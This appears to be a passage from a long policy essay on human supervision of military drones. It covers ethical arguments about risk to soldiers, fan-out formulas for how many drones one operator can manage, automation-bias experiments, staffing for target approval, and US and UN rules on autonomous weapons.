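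The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that states have a moral duty to use drones instead of crewed aircraft when they can. He had served in the US Air Force for eight years, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

His argument rests on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to potentially lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. If a drone can do a justified mission as well as a crewed aircraft, sending a crew puts them at unnecessary risk.

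This is a serious objection to a required human presence. Suppose an army could carry out a justified rescue with machines alone, but a rule made it send 20 soldiers as well to keep its government cautious about war. If one of them died, the army could tell the family only that the risk had helped to prevent other wars, not that the death had helped the mission.

By the same reasoning, an army might have to give up body armour and field hospitals, because they also reduce the harm war does to the side that has them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could reply that armour leaves soldiers in danger, while a fully automated force might leave none. That is a large difference in degree, but the rule is still unfair to the soldiers it puts at risk.

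However, Strawser's principle applies only if the safer method does not violate the demands of justice or "make the world worse". Drones would fail that test if they led to enough unjust wars. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post, quotes Strawser accepting that drones could make it easier to go to war, and treats this as the main objection to them. The disagreement is therefore partly about how governments behave, and the evidence on that is mixed.

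The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers should accept danger for a different reason, which is that they must try to spare civilians even at greater risk to their own lives. Under his rule, a crewed aircraft should fly low rather than high if doing so would save civilians. But the rule gives much less reason to prefer a crewed aircraft to a drone that can fly just as low and watch for longer. Olsthoorn points out that rejecting the drone might then increase the danger to both civilians and crew merely to prove the crew's courage.

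Strawser's argument supports taking people out of danger. Remote control already does this for a Reaper crew, so the argument gives no reason to replace that crew with software, though it might give one to replace a Ukrainian drone pilot near the front. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons more directly, arguing that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly and that some autonomous weapons will do so.

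A country could also restrain its government's use of force without risking soldiers' lives to do so. For example, a law could require parliament to approve every drone campaign and renew its approval after a few months. Such votes would probably be easier to win when no soldiers were at risk, so the law might restrain a government less than casualties do.

### A smaller country under attack

The case for keeping people in danger is strongest for a powerful country choosing whether to start a war, and much weaker for a country that has been invaded. Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded it, not because it expected few losses, and every soldier it replaces with a machine is one fewer it has to find from a population smaller than Russia's.

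A rule requiring human presence could favour the larger country. If both sides agreed to keep at least one soldier in the battle area for every ten autonomous machines, a country able to send 300,000 soldiers could use up to three million machines, while one able to send 100,000 could use only one million. The smaller country could not make up for its shortage of soldiers by building more machines, though doing so may be its main reason for wanting them.

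But a smaller country also benefits if its enemy has to risk soldiers. It deters invasion partly by threatening to kill the invaders, and that threat disappears if the invaders are all machines. It would gain from a rule that bound only large aggressors, but no aggressor is likely to accept one. If only the smaller country limited itself, it would give up a defence and gain nothing, as in the two-state game.

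Simmons-Edler and colleagues allow an exception for an extreme version of this problem, which they describe as hypothetical. They concede that other countries might need fully autonomous weapons to deter an aggressive power if it refused all limits and developed autonomous weapons that conventional forces, human-controlled weapons and nuclear deterrence could not counter.

The exception is too narrow to help a country like Ukraine, because Russia's drones do not have to be unstoppable to kill Ukrainian soldiers whom machines could have replaced. A broader exception for self-defence would cover Ukraine, but aggressors could invoke it too, since they usually claim to be defending themselves.

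An exception for particular weapons would be harder to abuse. Interceptor drones that attack only unmanned aircraft protect cities but are of little use for occupying a neighbour, so a country could automate them without making invasion much more attractive. They could still help an aggressor indirectly by protecting it from retaliation. Ground robots that could seize and hold a town would raise the original concern about invasion in full, even if a country under attack built them first.

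## How many machines one person can supervise

The earlier examples assumed that one operator could supervise five or ten drones. Whether this is possible depends on how long each drone works without help and how long the operator takes to help it. Robotics researchers combine these two times in a measure called fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can keep supervising at once.

### The fan-out formula

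In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot whose operator has stopped paying attention to it. The robot drives in a straight line until it meets a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the problem, choose a solution and give new instructions. Olsen and Goodrich call this "interaction effort" because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.

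The two quantities give the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

attention share = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time:

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention share = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. While it works alone, the operator has time to help four others for 5 minutes each. The first robot is the "plus one", which brings the total to five robots per operator.

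A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. A robot that drives at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next rock. Its neglect time doubles, so the operator can run more robots, but each gets half as much done.

Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot leave it alone for less time. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that older formulas are too optimistic partly because neglect time mixes what a robot can do with how people behave. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead use activity time, which is the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. An operator may not want to leave a robot alone for that long, especially if it is armed.

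The Reaper's autopilot can fly for hours, but the Air Force's policy of keeping both operators in control sets the acceptable neglect time at zero, so each crew can fly only one aircraft. If one crew flew three, as CSIS proposes, each Reaper would have to fly unattended for at least twice as long as the crew spent on it, or two hours for every hour of attention.

### Waiting for the operator

The simple formula assumes that machines need help one at a time. If two need it together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time:

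fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many machines a person can control, not an exact prediction.

The test of the correction involved 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences, and had to change the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. Time spent waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while time spent waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds.

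Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software the participants used. The reduction was 36 percent even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. To help operators, another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them at that moment. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

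### One pilot and five bombers

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns up to five bombers to one pilot. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, according to Euromaidan Press, and the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. The pilot connects to each bomber for only a few minutes to line up the strike.

Each bomber has a neglect time of about 50 minutes, which it spends flying out and back. If each strike takes the pilot 5 minutes, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 50 ÷ 5 + 1, or 11. To supervise that many, the pilot would need the bombers to reach their targets at five-minute intervals and would never have a break. If each bomber also waits 5 minutes for the pilot, the corrected formula gives 50 ÷ 10 + 1, or 6.

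The number of bombers one person can supervise depends heavily on the time per strike, which the unit describes only as a few minutes. The table rounds down to whole bombers.

| Pilot's time per strike | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with 5 minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 17 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 4 |

The reported maximum of five is close to the corrected figure of six, but this does not confirm the formula, because the interaction and waiting times are assumptions. Lasar's Group may also stop at five for other reasons, such as a shortage of bombers or of people to load them.

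A pilot also needs some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If each strike takes 5 minutes, a pilot with 11 bombers is always busy, and one with seven is busy for 35 of every 55 minutes, or 64 percent of the time. With five bombers the figure is 45 percent, which leaves room for a strike that takes longer than planned.

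### When the bombers arrive together

These calculations work only if the strikes are spread out. If five bombers reach a target at the same moment to overwhelm its defences, and the pilot spends 5 minutes on each, the second waits 5 minutes and the fifth waits 20. The average wait is 10 minutes, and the corrected formula gives a fan-out of just over four. Even that is too optimistic, because the enemy has 20 minutes to shoot down the last bomber while it waits.

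For a simultaneous attack, the limit depends on how long the last bomber can wait:

bombers per pilot = (longest acceptable wait ÷ interaction time) + 1

One pilot can handle two bombers if a bomber can safely wait 5 minutes, but only one if it cannot wait at all. In that case a longer flight to the target does not help, because the pilot cannot use the 50 minutes of automatic flight to line up a strike in advance.

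Lasar's Group avoids the problem by having a pilot carry out the bombing runs one after another. That gives up some surprise and lets the defenders deal with one bomber at a time. A unit that wants all five to strike together could have one pilot supervise the flight out and give each bomber its own pilot for the last 5 minutes. The five pilots could spend the rest of the hour on other raids. Without enough pilots for the final minutes, software would have to complete some of the attacks.

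### What Ukrainian users report

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported on 6 November 2026 that multi-drone control had helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries. The ministry had an interest in good results, because it and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, were trying to expand the technology's use.

The ministry did not publish the number of deliveries or the number of drones per operator. Doubling deliveries does not necessarily mean that each operator supervised twice as many drones, because the battalion may also have received more drones or flown more hours. Cargo suits one-to-many control better than attack does, because an operator can usually delay a delivery by a few minutes but not a strike on a moving vehicle.

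Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian drone-swarm software company Swarmer, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that the software has cut the people needed for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. He also says that Ukrainians have used it in more than 70,000 operations, though he has a commercial interest in both figures.

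The typical Swarmer mission still uses only three drones, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. One operator therefore supervises three drones, but the crew as a whole has one person per drone. That is still a large saving if the original nine people also flew three drones, because each drone would then have needed three people. Adding drones would save more only if the planner and navigator could also handle the extra drones.

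Swarmer had successfully tested its software with up to 25 drones, was preparing a test with 100, and had designed it to coordinate as many as 690. Even if the software can coordinate that many, a three-person crew might still be unable to choose targets for hundreds of drones.

One operator may be able to supervise several reconnaissance drones more easily than several bombers. Andrii Chulyk, head of Sine Engineering, told Oboronka that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. His company's software flies a Mavic to an observation point, keeps it there for 30 to 40 minutes and brings it back, while the pilot only turns the camera. One operator can then run several Mavics, but somebody has to watch the video. If the operator has to watch every feed continuously, he has no neglect time and his fan-out is one.

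### Trials with larger groups

Military trials have used far more machines than these Ukrainian crews do, but some did not test how many one person can supervise. In 2026, British, American and Australian troops flew drone swarms for a week near Copehill Down, after two weeks of preparation. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the main achievement was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data instantly. The troops also worked on common rules for what a swarm may do. The Army did not report how many drones each person supervised, so the trial provides little evidence about staffing.

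*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, describes CODE, an earlier programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that tested one-to-many control. DARPA said in 2019 that each aircraft normally had at least one operator, while CODE let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. Some CODE trials took place without communications or satellite navigation.

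The highest ratios come from another DARPA programme, OFFSET, which considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at an urban training site on Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size, though all three belonged to the team that developed the system.

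Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements of mental, physical, speech and listening effort and a model of visual effort. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commander often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed the missions.

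An average of 3.2 percent would amount to about six minutes of overload in a three-hour shift. Those minutes would matter little while the robots were crossing an empty street, but they could decide a mission if they all came when the robots met an enemy. Conditions were also easier than in war. The robots looked for printed tags, which their cameras could easily recognise, instead of real enemies, civilians and bombs. The commander was supposed to have a reliable link to the site, although individual robots lost contact when buildings blocked their line of sight to the base station.

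The commander could handle so many robots because he rarely dealt with them one by one. He could order a search of a building, and software would pick suitable robots nearby, plan their routes and replace any whose batteries ran low. The team had also prepared much of each mission beforehand. If ten bombers from Lasar's Group could share one 5-minute instruction in the same way, a pilot with a fan-out of 11 could in principle run 11 groups, or 110 bombers, though he would no longer line up each strike himself.

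A rival OFFSET team from the defence company Northrop Grumman reported a higher number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Earlier research had found that one person could command eight to twelve robots, depending on the circumstances. In another project, two people had controlled 50 aircraft, or 25 each.

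The user of the 174 vehicles had help from other staff. Over several exercises, the Northrop Grumman team had divided the human work into five roles, each about as much as one person could handle. A commander planned the mission, and an operator turned the plan into instructions for the swarm. A health engineer watched the network and fixed robots remotely, while a field operations officer and field staff launched, recovered and repaired them. Because the health engineer also supervised the robots, counting both the user and the health engineer gives 87 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field staff to fall as the technology improves.

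### Routine, demonstrated and advertised ratios

Some companies don't publish a ratio of drones to operators. In Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem*, the manufacturer Aeronautics claims that one person controlled "numerous" Orbiter surveillance drones from a single station, but it did not disclose how many, so military planners can't use the claim to decide how many operators a unit needs.

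| System | Machines per operator | Status | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1 for a crew of two | Routine | Air Force policy keeps both operators in control |
| Swarmer, usual mission | 3 for the person at the controls | Routine | 1 per person when the planner and navigator are included |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | Reported in use | Strikes happen one after another |
| Ukrainian multi-drone cargo flights | Not published | Reported in use | Manual control in the final minutes |
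| Swarmer, larger test | Not published | Demonstrated | Up to 25 drones in the swarm |
| OFFSET, Adams and colleagues' team | About 100 | Demonstrated in 2021 | Tags replaced real targets |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team | 174, or 87 with the health engineer | Demonstrated in 2021 | Other staff planned the mission and handled the robots |
| Aeronautics Orbiter | "Numerous" | Advertised | Company did not give the number |
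| Swarmer, design limit | Not published | Advertised | Software designed for up to 690 drones |

One person supervises far fewer machines in routine use than in demonstrations. Part of the gap may reflect the age of units' software, and part reflects the different work. The Ukrainian figures come from wartime crews who have to find and hit real targets, while the OFFSET commanders ran exercises they had rehearsed in simulation. For an army deciding how many operators to train next year, three to five machines per person is a safer assumption for attack missions than 100.

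### What lowers the ratio

Fan-out assumes that all the machines are alike and work independently. When they differ, an army can instead add up the share of the operator's time that each one needs. A bomber that needs 5 minutes in every 55 takes up 9 percent. If a scout drone needs 10 minutes in every 30, or 33 percent, two scouts and three bombers would take up 94 percent, and a fourth bomber would push the total above 100. An operator who could in theory run 11 bombers can therefore run only five machines when two of them are scouts.

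Machines that have to work closely together take even more of the operator's attention. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box from different corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight, so the second robot more than doubles the work.

Switching between machines also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the new machine is, what it has been doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. If switching added 2 minutes to each of the bomber pilot's 5-minute interventions, his fan-out without any waiting would fall from 11 to 8. The delay is likely to grow with the number of machines, since the pilot has more to remember and returns to each one less often. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on drone-control displays, adds that many systems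 spread the information over separate camera pictures, status panels and flat maps, which the operator has to combine in his head.

Failures are more disruptive than routine requests because nobody can schedule them. If a pilot supervising 11 bombers must spend 15 minutes on a damaged one, three others miss their turns, while a pilot supervising five has enough free time to recover. The Northrop Grumman team assigned failures to the health engineer, which kept the number of aircraft per operator high but required another person.

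Losses and reinforcements also change the size of a swarm during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Changing the number by two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy, though they felt a higher workload after small reductions than when the number stayed the same. Their accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more.

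Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones gradually where possible and consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task. Their experiment does not establish a limit for a real unit, because the volunteers were not trained operators and software could detect a missing drone automatically.

Jamming can make an otherwise workable arrangement fail. A designer may also limit communication even when no one is jamming it, to make a swarm harder to jam. Swarmer's operator, for instance, can transmit to the drones only once a minute. Navigation without satellites lengthens neglect time under jamming, but such navigation is harder on the ground than in the air. Robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross only short stretches without a link before the operator takes over again, because front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked.

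A broken link also makes requests for help pile up. A pilot with 11 bombers, one due every 5 minutes, would find four waiting after a 20-minute interruption and would have no free time to catch up. With five bombers, one due every 11 minutes, at most two would be waiting, and he could catch up within the next few strikes.

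## Whether a supervisor can still judge each attack

Fan-out measures only how many drones an operator can keep working, and an operator who can manage ten may not have time to judge what each is about to attack. Supporters of one-to-many control, such as Drake, say that the operator still authorises every attack. Those who expect competition to remove the operator think approval will become a formality well before it disappears. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "human-in-the-loop" was becoming a meaningless phrase, because it increasingly meant a person pressing a "go" button with minimal insight into what the weapon was doing or why.

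### How long each decision can take

A simple division gives the time available:

time per decision = time between one drone's proposals ÷ number of drones

If each of 20 drones proposes an attack every ten minutes, a supervisor who does nothing else has 30 seconds to judge each proposal. With five drones, he has two minutes. If he keeps 30 percent of his time free to avoid overload, these times fall to 21 seconds and 84 seconds.

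| Drones | One proposal per drone every 10 minutes | The same, with 30% of his time free | One proposal per drone every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 84 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 1 minute | 42 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 21 seconds | 3 minutes |

The pace of the fighting matters as much as the number of drones. A supervisor with 20 drones on a quiet front has three minutes per decision, more than a supervisor with five drones has in a busy battle.

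Proposals also arrive unevenly. If the 20 drones find targets independently, about one minute in seven will bring four or more proposals instead of the average two. The supervisor then has 15 seconds or less for each, unless he delays some. A pilot with one drone has also watched the ground on the way in, while a supervisor with 20 may often see the place for the first time when the proposal appears on his screen.

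### What a lawful decision involves

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not launch the attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes clear that they were wrong on either point, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

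The treaty gives no minimum time for any of this. A supervisor can probably recognise a tank in an empty field within a few seconds. A man carrying something long beside a farmhouse is much harder to judge, because the supervisor has to work out what he is holding and who might be in the house. Thirty seconds may not be enough to ask another unit what it can see. An army could say that nothing more was feasible in the time available, but a critic could reply that the army caused the shortage of time by giving one person 20 drones.

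The supervisor's duty to cancel an attack continues after he approves it. Suppose a drone needs a minute to reach its target, and he approves every proposal from his 20 drones. On average, two attacks will be under way while he judges a third. If a car drives up to one of the targets, he may not be looking at it.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even a supervisor with enough time may accept a bad proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that deserves trust.

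Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as tail shape. They practised on five pictures and then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an algorithm, recommended an identification that was correct or incorrect at random, and participants could then change their answer. The instructions described the analyst or algorithm as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

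They did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of changing was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice and change their answers, so the results may be weak evidence of how trained soldiers would behave.

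Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These appear to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

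The cadets also did better in practice, with 77 percent correct compared with 52 percent for the comparison group. The gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the experiment does not show that military training caused it, because the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and the two surveys were three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make this problem more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included advice from an algorithm, so there should have been about 1,560 trials with such advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. In those trials,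 a person who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected the advice.

Both experiments probably make approval look safer than it would be in one-to-many control. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, so they had their own opinion to compare with the advice. A drone supervisor usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent view. The participants also judged one aircraft at a time, so neither experiment measures what happens when one person supervises more drones.

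More accurate software would not fully solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, ten of them on the wrong target, and the supervisor catches eight of those ten, so two go ahead. If better software makes only two mistakes, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only one, one still goes ahead. The software makes 80 percent fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong attacks carried out falls by only half.

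### Two mistakes in air defence

Both kinds of error have already killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The people involved also made mistakes, and established practice encouraged them to leave the system on its automated settings.

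The Patriot case shows that having a person present is not enough if the organisation accepts the machine's output by default. The case is less informative about drones that attack ground targets. A Patriot crew that hesitates may die if the object on the screen is a missile, whereas a supervisor whose drone is circling a vehicle usually risks only missing a chance to attack.

In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner, which more human control would not have prevented. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted their own wrong judgement.

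People also misjudge targets when no software is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons, opening with a 27-hour firefight that his US Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. As his title suggests, one can defend human judgement without claiming that people seldom make mistakes. But the usual arguments for keeping a person in the decision, such as knowledge of the situation and responsibility for the result, require that person to have time to think.

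### What it costs to leave enough time

Armed forces have a strong incentive to reduce the number of people who check targets, as well as the number of pilots. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American corps used 20 people and targeting software called Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If some of the larger staff verified targets, the smaller team has less time to verify each one.

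An army can preserve time for judgement in several ways. The table gives rough staffing for 20 drones, based on two minutes for a careful decision, five minutes for an attack under manual control, and nobody being occupied more than 70 percent of the time. "Busy" means each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and "quiet" means every hour.

| Arrangement | People on duty when busy | People on duty when quiet |
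|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | 20 | 20 |
| Software flies the transit, pilots carry out attacks | 16 | 4 |
| Each supervisor flies and approves, with at most 15 decisions an hour | 8 | 2 |
| One flight supervisor and separate approvers | 7 | 2 |
| A commander approves an area and target type in advance | 1, plus planners | 1, plus planners |

Automating only the transit preserves the most control, because a person steers the drone and sees the target during the last few minutes of flight. Lasar's Group works this way. In a busy battle, it would only cut the staff from 20 people to 16, since 120 attacks an hour would keep 15 pilots occupied and one more person would have to watch the drones in transit. The reduction is far larger when attacks are rare.

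Software could easily enforce a limit on decisions per supervisor by refusing to show a sixteenth proposal within the hour. But unless the army added supervisors, one person could consider only 15 of the 120 proposals, and the other 105 would have to wait or lapse. Commanders who were losing would be tempted to raise the limit.

Separating the two jobs requires slightly fewer people, with one supervising the flying and six others only judging attacks. The approvers would need to know the law and the local situation but not how to fly. A Reaper crew already shares its decisions with commanders, analysts and lawyers. But an approver who has not followed the flight may miss something the flight supervisor noticed, such as a family leaving a nearby building.

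A larger operation shows how much the number of approvers matters. American forces used an AI chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that the Ukrainian news site Glavcom summarises. A single approver would have had about 86 seconds for each target, while ten on duty at once would have had about 14 minutes.

A commander might approve attacks in advance, for example on any armoured vehicle in a particular square of the map for the next hour. One person would watch for reasons to stop, but the drones would choose the individual vehicles, so they would be autonomous weapons. The people who plan the mission would also have to do more of the judging. If three analysts spend two hours checking each square and the approval lasts for one hour, six analysts have to be at work at any time to keep attacks in one square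 continuously approved. If the approval lasts for six hours, an average of one analyst is enough, but civilians have more time to arrive unnoticed.

This arrangement suits places where civilians are unlikely and targets are distinctive, such as warships at sea or Shahed drones in the air. In a town, much would depend on how certain the software had to be before it attacked. A commander who sets that level makes one decision that affects thousands of later ones. In Gaza, Israel used software called Lavender to recommend people as targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of the software reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

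An army could also make each approval more demanding. The interface could hide the software's label until the approver has identified the object in the picture, as the aircraft experiments did. If that lengthened each decision from two minutes to three, a busy force would need nine approvers instead of six, for a total of ten people. Commanders could also plant an occasional false target to check that approvers reject it, as some airports do with baggage screeners. One false target for every 20 real proposals would add 5 percent to the work, which the original six approvers could only just handle.

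These figures are for people on duty at one time. Staffing seven posts for a whole week takes about 30 people if each spends 40 hours at the controls, or 70 at the Reaper's crew ratio of 10 to 1. Giving each of the 20 drones its own pilot would take 84 or 200 people on the same assumptions. Careful approval would therefore save about two-thirds of the operators even in a busy battle, but it would not allow one person to control all 20 drones.

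### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including remotely operated ones. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, how long a decision should take or how many weapons one operator may supervise. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and co-wrote the aircraft experiments, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

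Some of the directive's safeguards could indirectly limit the number of drones per operator. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Senator Ruben Gallego's summary, in which weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographical area, resist enemy manipulation and "allow for termination". An operator with too many drones to stop one in time would arguably fail the last test. But a single button that recalled every drone might pass it without requiring the operator to judge any particular attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it, so software that only recommends targets to a person may fall outside it.

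The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise it and ordered annual reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved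 its own rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." That would put the person on the loop instead of in it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future.

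### Ukraine's position and the UN talks

Ukraine's position is clearer on international law than on its own practice. LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but that position sets no limit on how many drones one person in a Ukrainian unit may supervise today. The defence ministry's multi-drone system leaves the final minutes to manual control, but that design does not bind units that use other systems.

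The protocol would belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Under an earlier draft from the talks, dated May 2025, states were to take measures against automation bias "as much as possible", as Kahn and colleagues report. By September 2026 the text also required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. The United States and Russia had that requirement removed on the last day, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, another summary of the Washington Post's reporting. They also removed wording that systems must operate "predictably" and "reliably". Glavcom adds that the two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and spent about 15 hours proposing changes faster than smaller delegations could respond.

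The verification requirement would have come closest to limiting the supervision ratio. It set no maximum ratio, but an army could not have attacked more AI-selected targets than its people had time to verify. Its value would still have depended on what counted as verification, since someone who pressed a button after two seconds could claim to have verified the target.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,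 called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. That committee does not need consensus, so the countries opposed to binding rules could not block its vote.

None of these rules or proposals sets a maximum number of drones per person, and such a maximum would be a poor way to protect judgement. A limit of five would prevent one person from supervising 20 cargo drones, even though cargo drones don't attack anyone. It would also allow one person to supervise five drones that each propose an attack every minute, which leaves 12 seconds per decision. A minimum time per decision, or a limit on attacks per supervisor, would address the problem more directly. Control stations could record when each proposal appeared and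 when the supervisor answered it. These records would show whether an army routinely approved attacks in two seconds, but not whether a supervisor who took two minutes spent them looking at the target.

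## Whether staffing, jamming or speed drives autonomy

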